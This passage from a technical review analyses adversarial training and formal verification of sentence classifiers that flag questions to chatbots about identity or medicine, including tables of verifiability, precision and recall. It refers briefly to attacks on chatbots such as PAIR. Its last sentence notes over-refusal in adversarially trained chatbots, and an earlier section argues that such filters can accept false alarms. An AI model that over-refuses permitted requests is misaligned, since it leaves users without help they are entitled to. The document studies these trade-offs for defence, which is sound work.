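One possible explanation is that the network trained with character-level augmentation fitted the individual copies with a more irregular boundary that cuts through the space between them. It reached 99.1% accuracy on its training data but only 93.5% on the test sentences, compared with 96.3% and 94.5% after ordinary training. Another is that the larger training set led to more weight updates in each pass through the data. Mickisch and colleagues found that margins in image classifiers shrink as ordinary training continues, and the same may have happened here. Casadio and colleagues tested neither explanation.

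The comparison is also a rather weak test of the extra-examples explanation. Rajput and colleagues' result implies that even a flat boundary in 30 dimensions needs at least 31 added points to guarantee any margin. The whole training set contains many more copies than that, but each sentence has only five or six around it. PGD uses a new point for each sentence in every pass, so over 50 passes it could train on up to 50 different points per sentence. It therefore adds variety as well as difficulty.

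One could separate the effect of the extra points from the effect of the search by training on a random point from each region in every pass. This would use as many points as PGD, drawn from the same regions. If random points raised verifiability as much as PGD did, the search would be unnecessary. The typo experiments by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues suggest that they wouldn't, since edits found by a search helped much more than random ones. But those edits changed real characters, and the result might differ in a 30-dimensional box.

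### The choice of verifier

With ERAN, a different network did best on the medical data. The network trained on cubes had the highest verifiability for all eight kinds of region, including the Polyjuice regions, where semantic PGD had its largest advantage with Marabou.

| Medical: Polyjuice regions | Verified by ERAN (%) | Verified by Marabou (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.09 | 61.57 |
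| Polyjuice augmentation | 28.59 | 38.22 |
| PGD in ε-cubes | 59.76 | 66.22 |
| Semantic PGD in Polyjuice boxes | 57.36 | 82.24 |

On the robot data, semantic PGD remained ahead under ERAN for all seven kinds of semantic region, but by no more than 1.2 points.

Marabou's figures are closer to the true share of safe regions. It verified about 25 points more than ERAN for the network trained on Polyjuice boxes, but only 6.5 points more for the network trained on cubes. Training on cubes seems to produce a network that is easier to approximate, while training on Polyjuice boxes produces more safe regions that only a precise verifier can prove safe. A developer who can run only a fast, approximate verifier would therefore do better with cubes on this dataset.

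Even Marabou fails to verify some safe regions. Casadio and colleagues also ran αβ-CROWN, the best-performing verifier in the 2024 verification contest, on the network trained on Polyjuice boxes, using the same regions. It verified 88.41% of them, compared with 82.24% for Marabou. If αβ-CROWN's proofs are correct, at least 6.17% of the regions were safe but Marabou couldn't prove it, presumably because it ran out of time.

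That shortfall is larger than the 2.6 and 3.2 points by which semantic PGD beat cube training in two of the three main comparisons. If Marabou ran out of time more often on one network than on the other, their ranking could change. Casadio and colleagues report how much accuracy varied between training runs but give no such figure for verifiability, so it isn't clear whether a three-point difference would appear again if the experiment were repeated. The 16-point advantage on the Polyjuice regions is much harder to explain by timeouts, because Marabou would need to have missed far more safe regions for the network trained on cubes than for the one trained on boxes.

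### Size and direction

The 16-point advantage may also come from how far the Polyjuice boxes extend from the original sentence. The boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the cubes. In 30 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.06 would be enough to give the cubes roughly the same volume. But a box can be long on a few axes and narrow on the others, so the search can go much farther from the original sentence than it could in a cube of equal volume. Training on small cubes may not have covered points that far away.

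The size of the region clearly matters at the extremes. Casadio and colleagues also ran PGD inside a single box around the whole class, and inside boxes drawn around each of 50 to 250 clusters of sentences. After this training, ERAN still verified at most 1.33% of these large regions in the robot data and 6.00% in the medical data. With tiny cubes (ε = 0.005), training inside them raised the share verified in the robot data from 88.67% to 98.22%. PGD training can make a region verifiable only if the region is small enough for the network to give all of it one label without misclassifying the other class.

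Testing whether meaning matters apart from size requires regions that match the semantic boxes in volume but not in meaning.

1. Draw the usual Polyjuice box around each medical query. Record how far it extends from the original sentence in each direction.
2. Give each query the measurements of another query's box, chosen at random. The set of volumes and proportions stays exactly the same, but no box fits the rewordings of its own sentence.
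3. Train one network inside the original boxes and another inside the exchanged ones.
4. Verify both networks on the original boxes.

If both networks did equally well, a sentence's own rewordings would add nothing. The exchanged boxes would still contain some general information about rewording, because rewordings of different sentences may tend to move embeddings in similar directions. A stricter test would shuffle each box's widths among its axes, which keeps the volume but removes that information too.

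The linear case shows what a network could learn from the direction of a box. In the earlier box, with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.05, the search can go four times as far along the first axis, so adversarial training penalises the first weight four times as heavily as the second, whereas a square would give equal penalties. Training in the box therefore makes the classifier less sensitive in the direction where the rewordings vary most. If the rewordings keep the meaning, this knowledge is useful but limited. Shuffling the widths would make the network less sensitive in the wrong direction, and the original boxes should then be harder to verify.

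The shuffled version could make a box wide on an axis where sentences hardly vary, because ANTONIO's rotation orders the axes by how far the data extends along them. The search would then spend more time in regions without sentences than it does in a real Polyjuice box. Exchanging whole boxes between queries mostly avoids this problem, so running both versions would be sensible. Casadio and colleagues ran neither, and compared semantic boxes only with cubes of one fixed size.

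The Polyjuice result may not depend on preserved meaning. Polyjuice is less likely than a typo generator to keep the original meaning, yet its boxes gave the best results on the medical data. Character-level boxes did worse than cubes on their own regions. Casadio and colleagues describe Polyjuice as their strongest attack. If its boxes work better because they contain harder points, the result supports the worst-case explanation at least as much as the semantic one.

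### Why verifiability is not accuracy on new rewordings

Casadio and colleagues describe the regions they verified as surrounding sentences from the training data. When they trained a network with semantic PGD on word-level boxes and then verified the same boxes, they were measuring how well it had learned its training regions. A high score is still an achievement, because a proof covers infinitely many points and PGD trains on only a few. But it doesn't show how the classifier handles questions outside the training set.

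New rewordings of the training sentences can also fall outside the regions. About half of the new identity rewordings fell outside the word-level regions. Even if Marabou had verified all of those regions, a classifier could in principle have misclassified every rewording outside them.

A region can also fail verification even though the classifier handles the real sentences in it correctly, because the point that makes it fail may not correspond to any sentence. In the experiment that added Vicuna's rephrasings, the ordinarily trained classifier recognised most of the altered identity questions in the test set, although Marabou could verify hardly any of the regions. A method that corrects errors in parts of a region that contain no sentences can therefore raise verifiability a great deal while hardly changing the answers to real questions.

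Verifiability also depends on the shape of the regions and the choice of verifier. For the network trained on Polyjuice boxes, Casadio and colleagues also tried CORA, an approximate verifier that supports boxes and zonotopes. It verified 29.10% of the boxes but 55.73% of the zonotopes, which fit the same points more closely. Including αβ-CROWN's result, the verified share ranged from 29% to 88% for the same network and the same medical queries, even though the classifier's answers to actual sentences did not change.

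Another limitation is that the regions cover only one class. A classifier that labelled every vector an identity question would have 100% verifiability, because each region would receive its intended label. All the classifiers here scored above 92% on test accuracy, so none is that extreme. But a classifier can keep the same accuracy while missing fewer identity questions and raising more false alarms. Both kinds of PGD searched only around identity questions and medical queries, so training with them favoured enlarging those classes and did nothing equivalent to protect the opposite class.

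Casadio and colleagues also say that semantic PGD makes networks more verifiable "at no cost to generalisability". This is true by definition, because retraining a network can't change generalisability. A more informative test is whether the classifier labels new rewordings correctly. They ran this test on altered test sentences, and semantic PGD recognised more of the altered questions and medical queries than ordinary training did. But they didn't compare it with augmentation or cube training, so nobody can tell whether the boxes were responsible or whether any search around the same sentences would have done as well.

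*MixAT* trained chatbots on rewordings and perturbations, separately and together. Against the rewriting attack PAIR, the combination worked best on both Qwen2.5-32B and Zephyr-7B, as it did on the Polyjuice regions. But on Zephyr, rewordings alone helped more than perturbations alone, the reverse of the medical results. The relative importance of search and rewordings probably depends on the model and on what one measures. *MixAT* searched a ball around each rewording, so its success doesn't show that a box with a semantic shape is necessary.

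### Follow-up experiments and the safeNLP benchmark

In a follow-up experiment in the same paper, Casadio and colleagues replaced Polyjuice with Vicuna, mixed Vicuna's rephrasings with character- and word-level changes, and tried two larger embedding models alongside Sentence-BERT. The table shows the share of regions that Marabou verified after ordinary training and after semantic PGD.

| Embedding model | Robot: ordinary | Robot: semantic PGD | Medical: ordinary | Medical: semantic PGD |
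|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, 22 million weights | 2.56 | 15.92 | 58.71 | 70.61 |
| S-GPT, 1.3 billion weights | 0.34 | 11.27 | 11.02 | 20.19 |
| S-GPT, 2.7 billion weights | 0.35 | 11.63 | 13.44 | 24.92 |

Semantic PGD improved verifiability by 9 to 13 points in all six cases, so its advantage over ordinary training doesn't depend on one embedding model or one way of generating rewordings. Verifiability was much lower with the larger models. Casadio and colleagues attribute this to the volume of the regions, which was more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in the S-GPT spaces. These experiments had no cube or augmentation condition either, so they reproduce the overall gain but don't help explain it.

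The team contributed the safeNLP benchmark to VNN-COMP, and it first appeared in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Competing programs receive a network and a region, and must either prove that the network labels the whole region correctly or find a point that it mislabels. The published results include both outcomes, and for some regions the fastest program needed less than two seconds.

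The benchmark returned in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). It contains only two networks, one for the robot questions and one for the medical queries. The contest can therefore compare verifiers on the same network but not training methods, because that would require several networks trained on the same data in different ways.

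No other team appears to have published a replication of the four-way comparison, though a small one would be easy to miss. The evidence therefore comes mainly from one group, one network with 128 hidden units and two English datasets. The networks are small enough that a replication could train them many times and measure how much verifiability varies between runs. It could also use the faster verifiers from the contest, which could settle many of the regions on which Marabou may have run out of time.

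## Paraphrases that change the meaning, and boundaries that take in too much

Semantic PGD trains a classifier to give every point in a box the label of the original sentence. This is right only if the rewordings that set the size of the box keep that label, and if the embedding function doesn't put sentences of the other class in the box. Casadio and colleagues found cases where each assumption fails in their experiment with Vicuna.

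### How often a rewording keeps its label

Two annotators judged the same 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. They rated grammar and similarity of meaning, and decided whether the altered sentence still deserved the original's label. The table gives their answers on the label, in percent.

| Data and type of change | Pairs | Annotator 1: kept / changed / unsure | Annotator 2: kept / changed / unsure |
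|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: character and word edits | 110 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 85 / 5 / 10 |
| Robot: Vicuna | 50 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 70 / 24 / 6 |
| Medical: character and word edits | 80 | 90 / 0 / 10 | 97.5 / 0 / 2.5 |
| Medical: Vicuna | 50 | 88 / 4 / 8 | 74 / 0 / 26 |

Typos and small edits rarely changed the label, but Vicuna's paraphrases changed it for a fifth to a quarter of the identity questions. One original question, about computers that can feel emotions, was "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" Vicuna reworded it as "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". Replacing "you" with "it" turns a question about the listener into one about computers in general. Both annotators rated the two sentences as very similar in meaning but said that the label no longer applied.

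The annotators gave similar totals but often disagreed about individual sentences. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for their labels over all 290 pairs was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ICC treats answers as points on a scale, and the codes were 1 for yes, 2 for no and 3 for unsure. If the calculation used those codes directly, it treated yes and unsure as further apart than yes and no, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. The totals are easier to interpret. One annotator accepted 39 of Vicuna's 50 robot rewordings and the other accepted 35, so they accepted between 24 and 35 of the same ones.

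A small share of bad rewordings can affect many boxes, because each box must contain every version of its sentence. Each robot box in this experiment used about four of Vicuna's rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 20% chance of changing the label, 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, of the boxes would contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. The real share is probably lower, since the errors are likely to cluster on questions that are hard to rephrase. But a rewording whose meaning has changed may also land far from the others, which would stretch the box.

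### Filtering by cosine similarity

Nobody can check tens of thousands of rewordings by hand, so Casadio and colleagues tried an automatic filter. It measures the angle between the embeddings a and b of the original and the rewording:

cosine similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter discards rewordings that score 0.6 or less, an angle of about 53 degrees or more. With Sentence-BERT, it kept 99% of the word-level edits of identity questions and 67% of Vicuna's rewordings. With the largest embedding model, it kept 82% of the same Vicuna rewordings, so the choice of embedding strongly affects how many rewordings pass.

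The filter relies on the embedding function that it is supposed to guard against. It passes two sentences with different meanings if the embedding puts them close together, and it throws away a useful paraphrase if the embedding puts it far from the original, perhaps because the two share no words. Even a perfect measure of similarity would probably keep the sentence about computers with feelings, since the annotators found it very similar to the original.

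Filtering made the boxes smaller. After semantic PGD on the smaller boxes, Marabou verified 21.89% of them in the robot data, up from 15.92%. This increase doesn't show that the filter removed the right sentences. Casadio and colleagues could have tested that directly by running the filter on the 290 annotated pairs, but they report no such test.

### Embedding error

The second assumption concerns sentences of the other class that land inside a box, where a proof would guarantee them the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose a third measure to report alongside verifiability and generalisability:

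embedding error = (regions containing at least one sentence of the wrong class) / (all regions).

They estimated it by altering the sentences of the other class in the same ways and checking where the embeddings fell. The highest error was 0.09%, with 3 of the 3,400 robot regions containing a sentence of the wrong class. None of the 989 medical regions contained one.

One of the sentences that wrongly fell inside a boundary was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?" Some of the errors may come from the dataset's labels. For example, the robot data labels the scrambled sentence "are robot you you a" as not asking about identity, although the program that reorders words could produce something very similar from "Are you a robot?"

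The low figures need two qualifications. The same boxes had different error counts for different networks, so the count evidently covers only boxes that Marabou had verified, while the denominator includes all of them. As a share of verified robot boxes, the error was roughly 1% for the ordinary network with Sentence-BERT and between 0.2% and 0.6% for the networks trained with semantic PGD. (Each of these figures rests on three boxes at most.)

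The measure also covers only altered versions of sentences from the other class. If a rewording of an identity question no longer asks about identity, it still lies inside its box by construction, but it doesn't count as an error. The embedding error can therefore be 0.09% even if Vicuna changes a fifth of the labels.

### Fewer missed questions, more false alarms

The effect on classification is much larger. Two standard measures describe it, here with identity questions as the class to detect:

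precision = (identity questions flagged) / (all sentences flagged)

recall = (identity questions flagged) / (all identity questions).

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed questions. (A footnote in the paper swaps the two definitions, but the paper's results fit the standard ones.) The table shows results on altered test sentences. The last two columns convert precision and recall into errors per 100 identity questions or medical queries.

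| Data and embedding model | Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, Sentence-BERT | Ordinary | 94.77 | 71.86 | 28 | 4 |
| Robot, Sentence-BERT | Semantic PGD | 81.25 | 94.66 | 5 | 22 |
| Robot, S-GPT 2.7B | Ordinary | 95.49 | 69.82 | 30 | 3 |
| Robot, S-GPT 2.7B | Semantic PGD | 58.46 | 98.99 | 1 | 70 |
| Medical, Sentence-BERT | Ordinary | 95.20 | 89.64 | 10 | 5 |
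| Medical, Sentence-BERT | Semantic PGD | 92.38 | 95.17 | 5 | 8 |

With Sentence-BERT, semantic PGD made the classifier miss far fewer reworded identity questions but raise over five times as many false alarms. For every 100 identity questions in the test, the ordinary classifier flagged 76 sentences and the robust one flagged 117, so the region accepted as identity questions had grown. Marabou could also verify more boxes, so the boundary had moved away from many of the identity questions. Their margins rose in that sense, but the boundary became looser because it took in more of the other class. The same happened on the ruler, where the widest-margin boundary at 5 took in "Do you like robots?"

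With the largest embedding model, precision on the ordinary test set fell from 96.74% to 60.18% while recall rose to 99.80%. The two robot classes are equal in size, so a classifier that flagged everything would have 50% precision and 100% recall. This model flagged about two thirds of the sentences that don't ask about identity. The boxes in its embedding space are vastly larger, so the search could push the boundary much farther out.

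Bad rewordings don't seem to explain most of the loss, unless the cosine filter fails to catch them. Training on filtered boxes raised precision on the altered robot sentences only from 81.25% to 82.89%, and recall fell by half a point. Most of the false alarms also lie outside the verified boxes, so neither the proofs nor the embedding error covers them. Only 72 of 40,270 altered sentences from the other class fell inside the boxes that Marabou verified for the robust Sentence-BERT classifier, but that classifier wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of such sentences in the test set.

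A more likely cause is that the search protected only the identity questions. Searching around the near misses as well, or using the counterfactual pairs discussed earlier, might restore some precision.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in recall required robust training. A developer could instead lower the ordinary classifier's threshold for g(x), for example from 0 to −1, and catch more identity questions but raise more false alarms. Showing that semantic PGD gives the boundary a better shape would require comparing the two classifiers at equal precision, but Casadio and colleagues report only one threshold. Total errors with Sentence-BERT fell slightly on both datasets, from 32 to 27 on the robot data and from 15 to 13 on the medical data, which is mildly encouraging. With the largest model, total errors rose from 33 to 71 on the robot data.

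### When a safety filter can accept false alarms

Casadio and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed questions in a filter in front of a chatbot, because a needless "I am an AI" annoys a user but breaks no law. This reasoning depends on which class the boxes protect. If a filter used the same method to enlarge the class of messages that are safe to answer, it could let in dangerous ones.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on how often people ask. On the altered robot sentences with Sentence-BERT, semantic PGD avoided about 23 misses and added about 18 false alarms per 100 identity questions. Suppose a chatbot receives k other messages for every identity question, and those messages are as confusing as the ones in the test. Semantic PGD then reduces the total cost if

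(cost of a miss) / (cost of a false alarm) > 0.8k.

For the trade-off to be worthwhile, a miss only has to be about as bad as a false alarm if the two kinds of message are equally common, but about 800 times as bad if one message in a thousand asks about identity. These figures use a multiplier of 0.8, which rises to 2.3 with the largest embedding model. They probably exaggerate the problem, because most real messages look less like identity questions than the near misses in the robot data do. The trade-off is much better for medical queries, and a chatbot that must not give medical advice could reasonably accept it.

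### Ignoring changes that matter

The loss of precision fits a more general argument about robustness, which researchers first developed for images. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) reported that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's activations. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that training for robustness to small changes can make this insensitivity worse. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label, which is useless even though it is perfectly robust in the usual sense. The robot classifier with the largest embedding model had moved some way towards this extreme.

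Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that the problem arises when the distance used to define robustness doesn't match the labels. Suppose that "Are you a doctor?" is at distance 0.3 from "Are you a robot?", and "Am I speaking with a person?" is at distance 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) If the classifier is robust only within a radius of less than 0.3, it can still miss the question about a person. Robustness within a radius of 0.8 covers that question but makes the classifier get the doctor question wrong. No radius rules out both mistakes.

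A better distance would place every sentence closer to all sentences of its own class than to any sentence of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because a developer who had one could take one labelled example of each class and correctly classify any new sentence by giving it the label of the closest example.

They tested the argument on MNIST's handwritten digits. They altered images enough to change the digit, while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, and asked 40 people to label the results. One network came with a proof that it would keep the correct label on 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that a program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the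 time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but for many of these images the label it guaranteed was no longer correct.

Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained on changes smaller than 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended one, so the size of the 0.4 change does not fully explain the problem. The effect also extended to edits larger than those used in training. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on meaning-changing edits of 0.3 or more, which resembles the false alarms outside the verified boxes. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

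Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that points the other way. Engstrom and colleagues found that robust networks rarely give nearly identical logits to images of different classes, whereas ordinary networks often do. The two findings are compatible because two images can have quite different logits and still get the same label.

The argument does not rule out semantic PGD. Unlike a ball, a box could be long in the direction of "Am I speaking with a person?" and narrow in the direction of "Are you a doctor?" If every sentence in the box had the same label, training inside it would not force the classifier to ignore a change that matters. The low embedding error suggests that the verified boxes come fairly close to this for the sentences tested, but the precision results show that the boundary still moves too far elsewhere.

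### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested the argument on text with two kinds of attack. One swaps words for synonyms, which should not change the answer. The other swaps one word for its antonym, which usually should change it, so this attack succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. Of the defences they compared, SAFER makes random synonym swaps throughout training, while A2T searches for harmful ones. The inference task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and the Quora task is to predict whether two questions are duplicates. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

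| Task and model | Attack | Ordinary | A2T | SAFER | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | Synonym | 36.6 | 21.7 | 10.6 | 25.7 |
| Inference, BERT | Antonym | 57.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | Synonym | 30.9 | 19.8 | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | Antonym | 55.9 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 33.0 |
| Quora, BERT | Synonym | 21.2 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 15.7 |
| Quora, BERT | Antonym | 44.9 | 36.3 | 50.1 | 16.2 |

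SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made every model easier to fool with antonyms. Chen and colleagues conclude that standard adversarial training makes models more vulnerable in this way, but their results for A2T hardly support that. With A2T, the antonym results barely changed on inference and improved by almost 9 points for BERT on the Quora task. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, SAFER made the Quora models more vulnerable but had no significant effect on the inference models.

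The synonym list may be part of the cause. Chen and colleagues describe taking synonyms from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors based on the contexts in which words appear, which can put "good" close to "bad". If some of the "synonyms" were antonyms, SAFER was directly training the models to ignore the change in meaning, much as a bad paraphrase does in a semantic box. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

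Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of swap. If d is the distance between two texts inside the model, the version in the table adds the penalty

max(0, d(x, synonym version) + m − d(x, antonym version)),

which is zero once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. This greatly reduced antonym attacks and kept some of the protection against synonyms, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attacks used the same kinds of swap as the training, though, so the results say little about other changes of meaning.

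Models that have had no robust training also ignore changes of meaning. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) gave BERT a passage about Fort Caroline, which the Spanish renamed San Mateo. BERT correctly answered a question about the fort's new name with 98% confidence. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with 99% confidence. They searched over such name changes and found a question that fooled BERT in this way for 54.7% of the examples the search could attack.

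Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT to say that the altered questions had no answer. Training on random alterations reduced the error rate to 18.9%, and training on alterations found by an adversarial search reduced it to 28.3%. Both defences also worked on names not used in training. Again, the improvement on one class came with a decline on the other. After training on random alterations, BERT gave exactly the right answer to 66.1% of answerable questions, down from 70.1%. So adversarial training can also make a model more sensitive to meaning, if the search looks for changes that should alter the answer.

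The over-refusal seen in adversarially trained chatbots is a similar trade-off, and there too its size depended on the training method.
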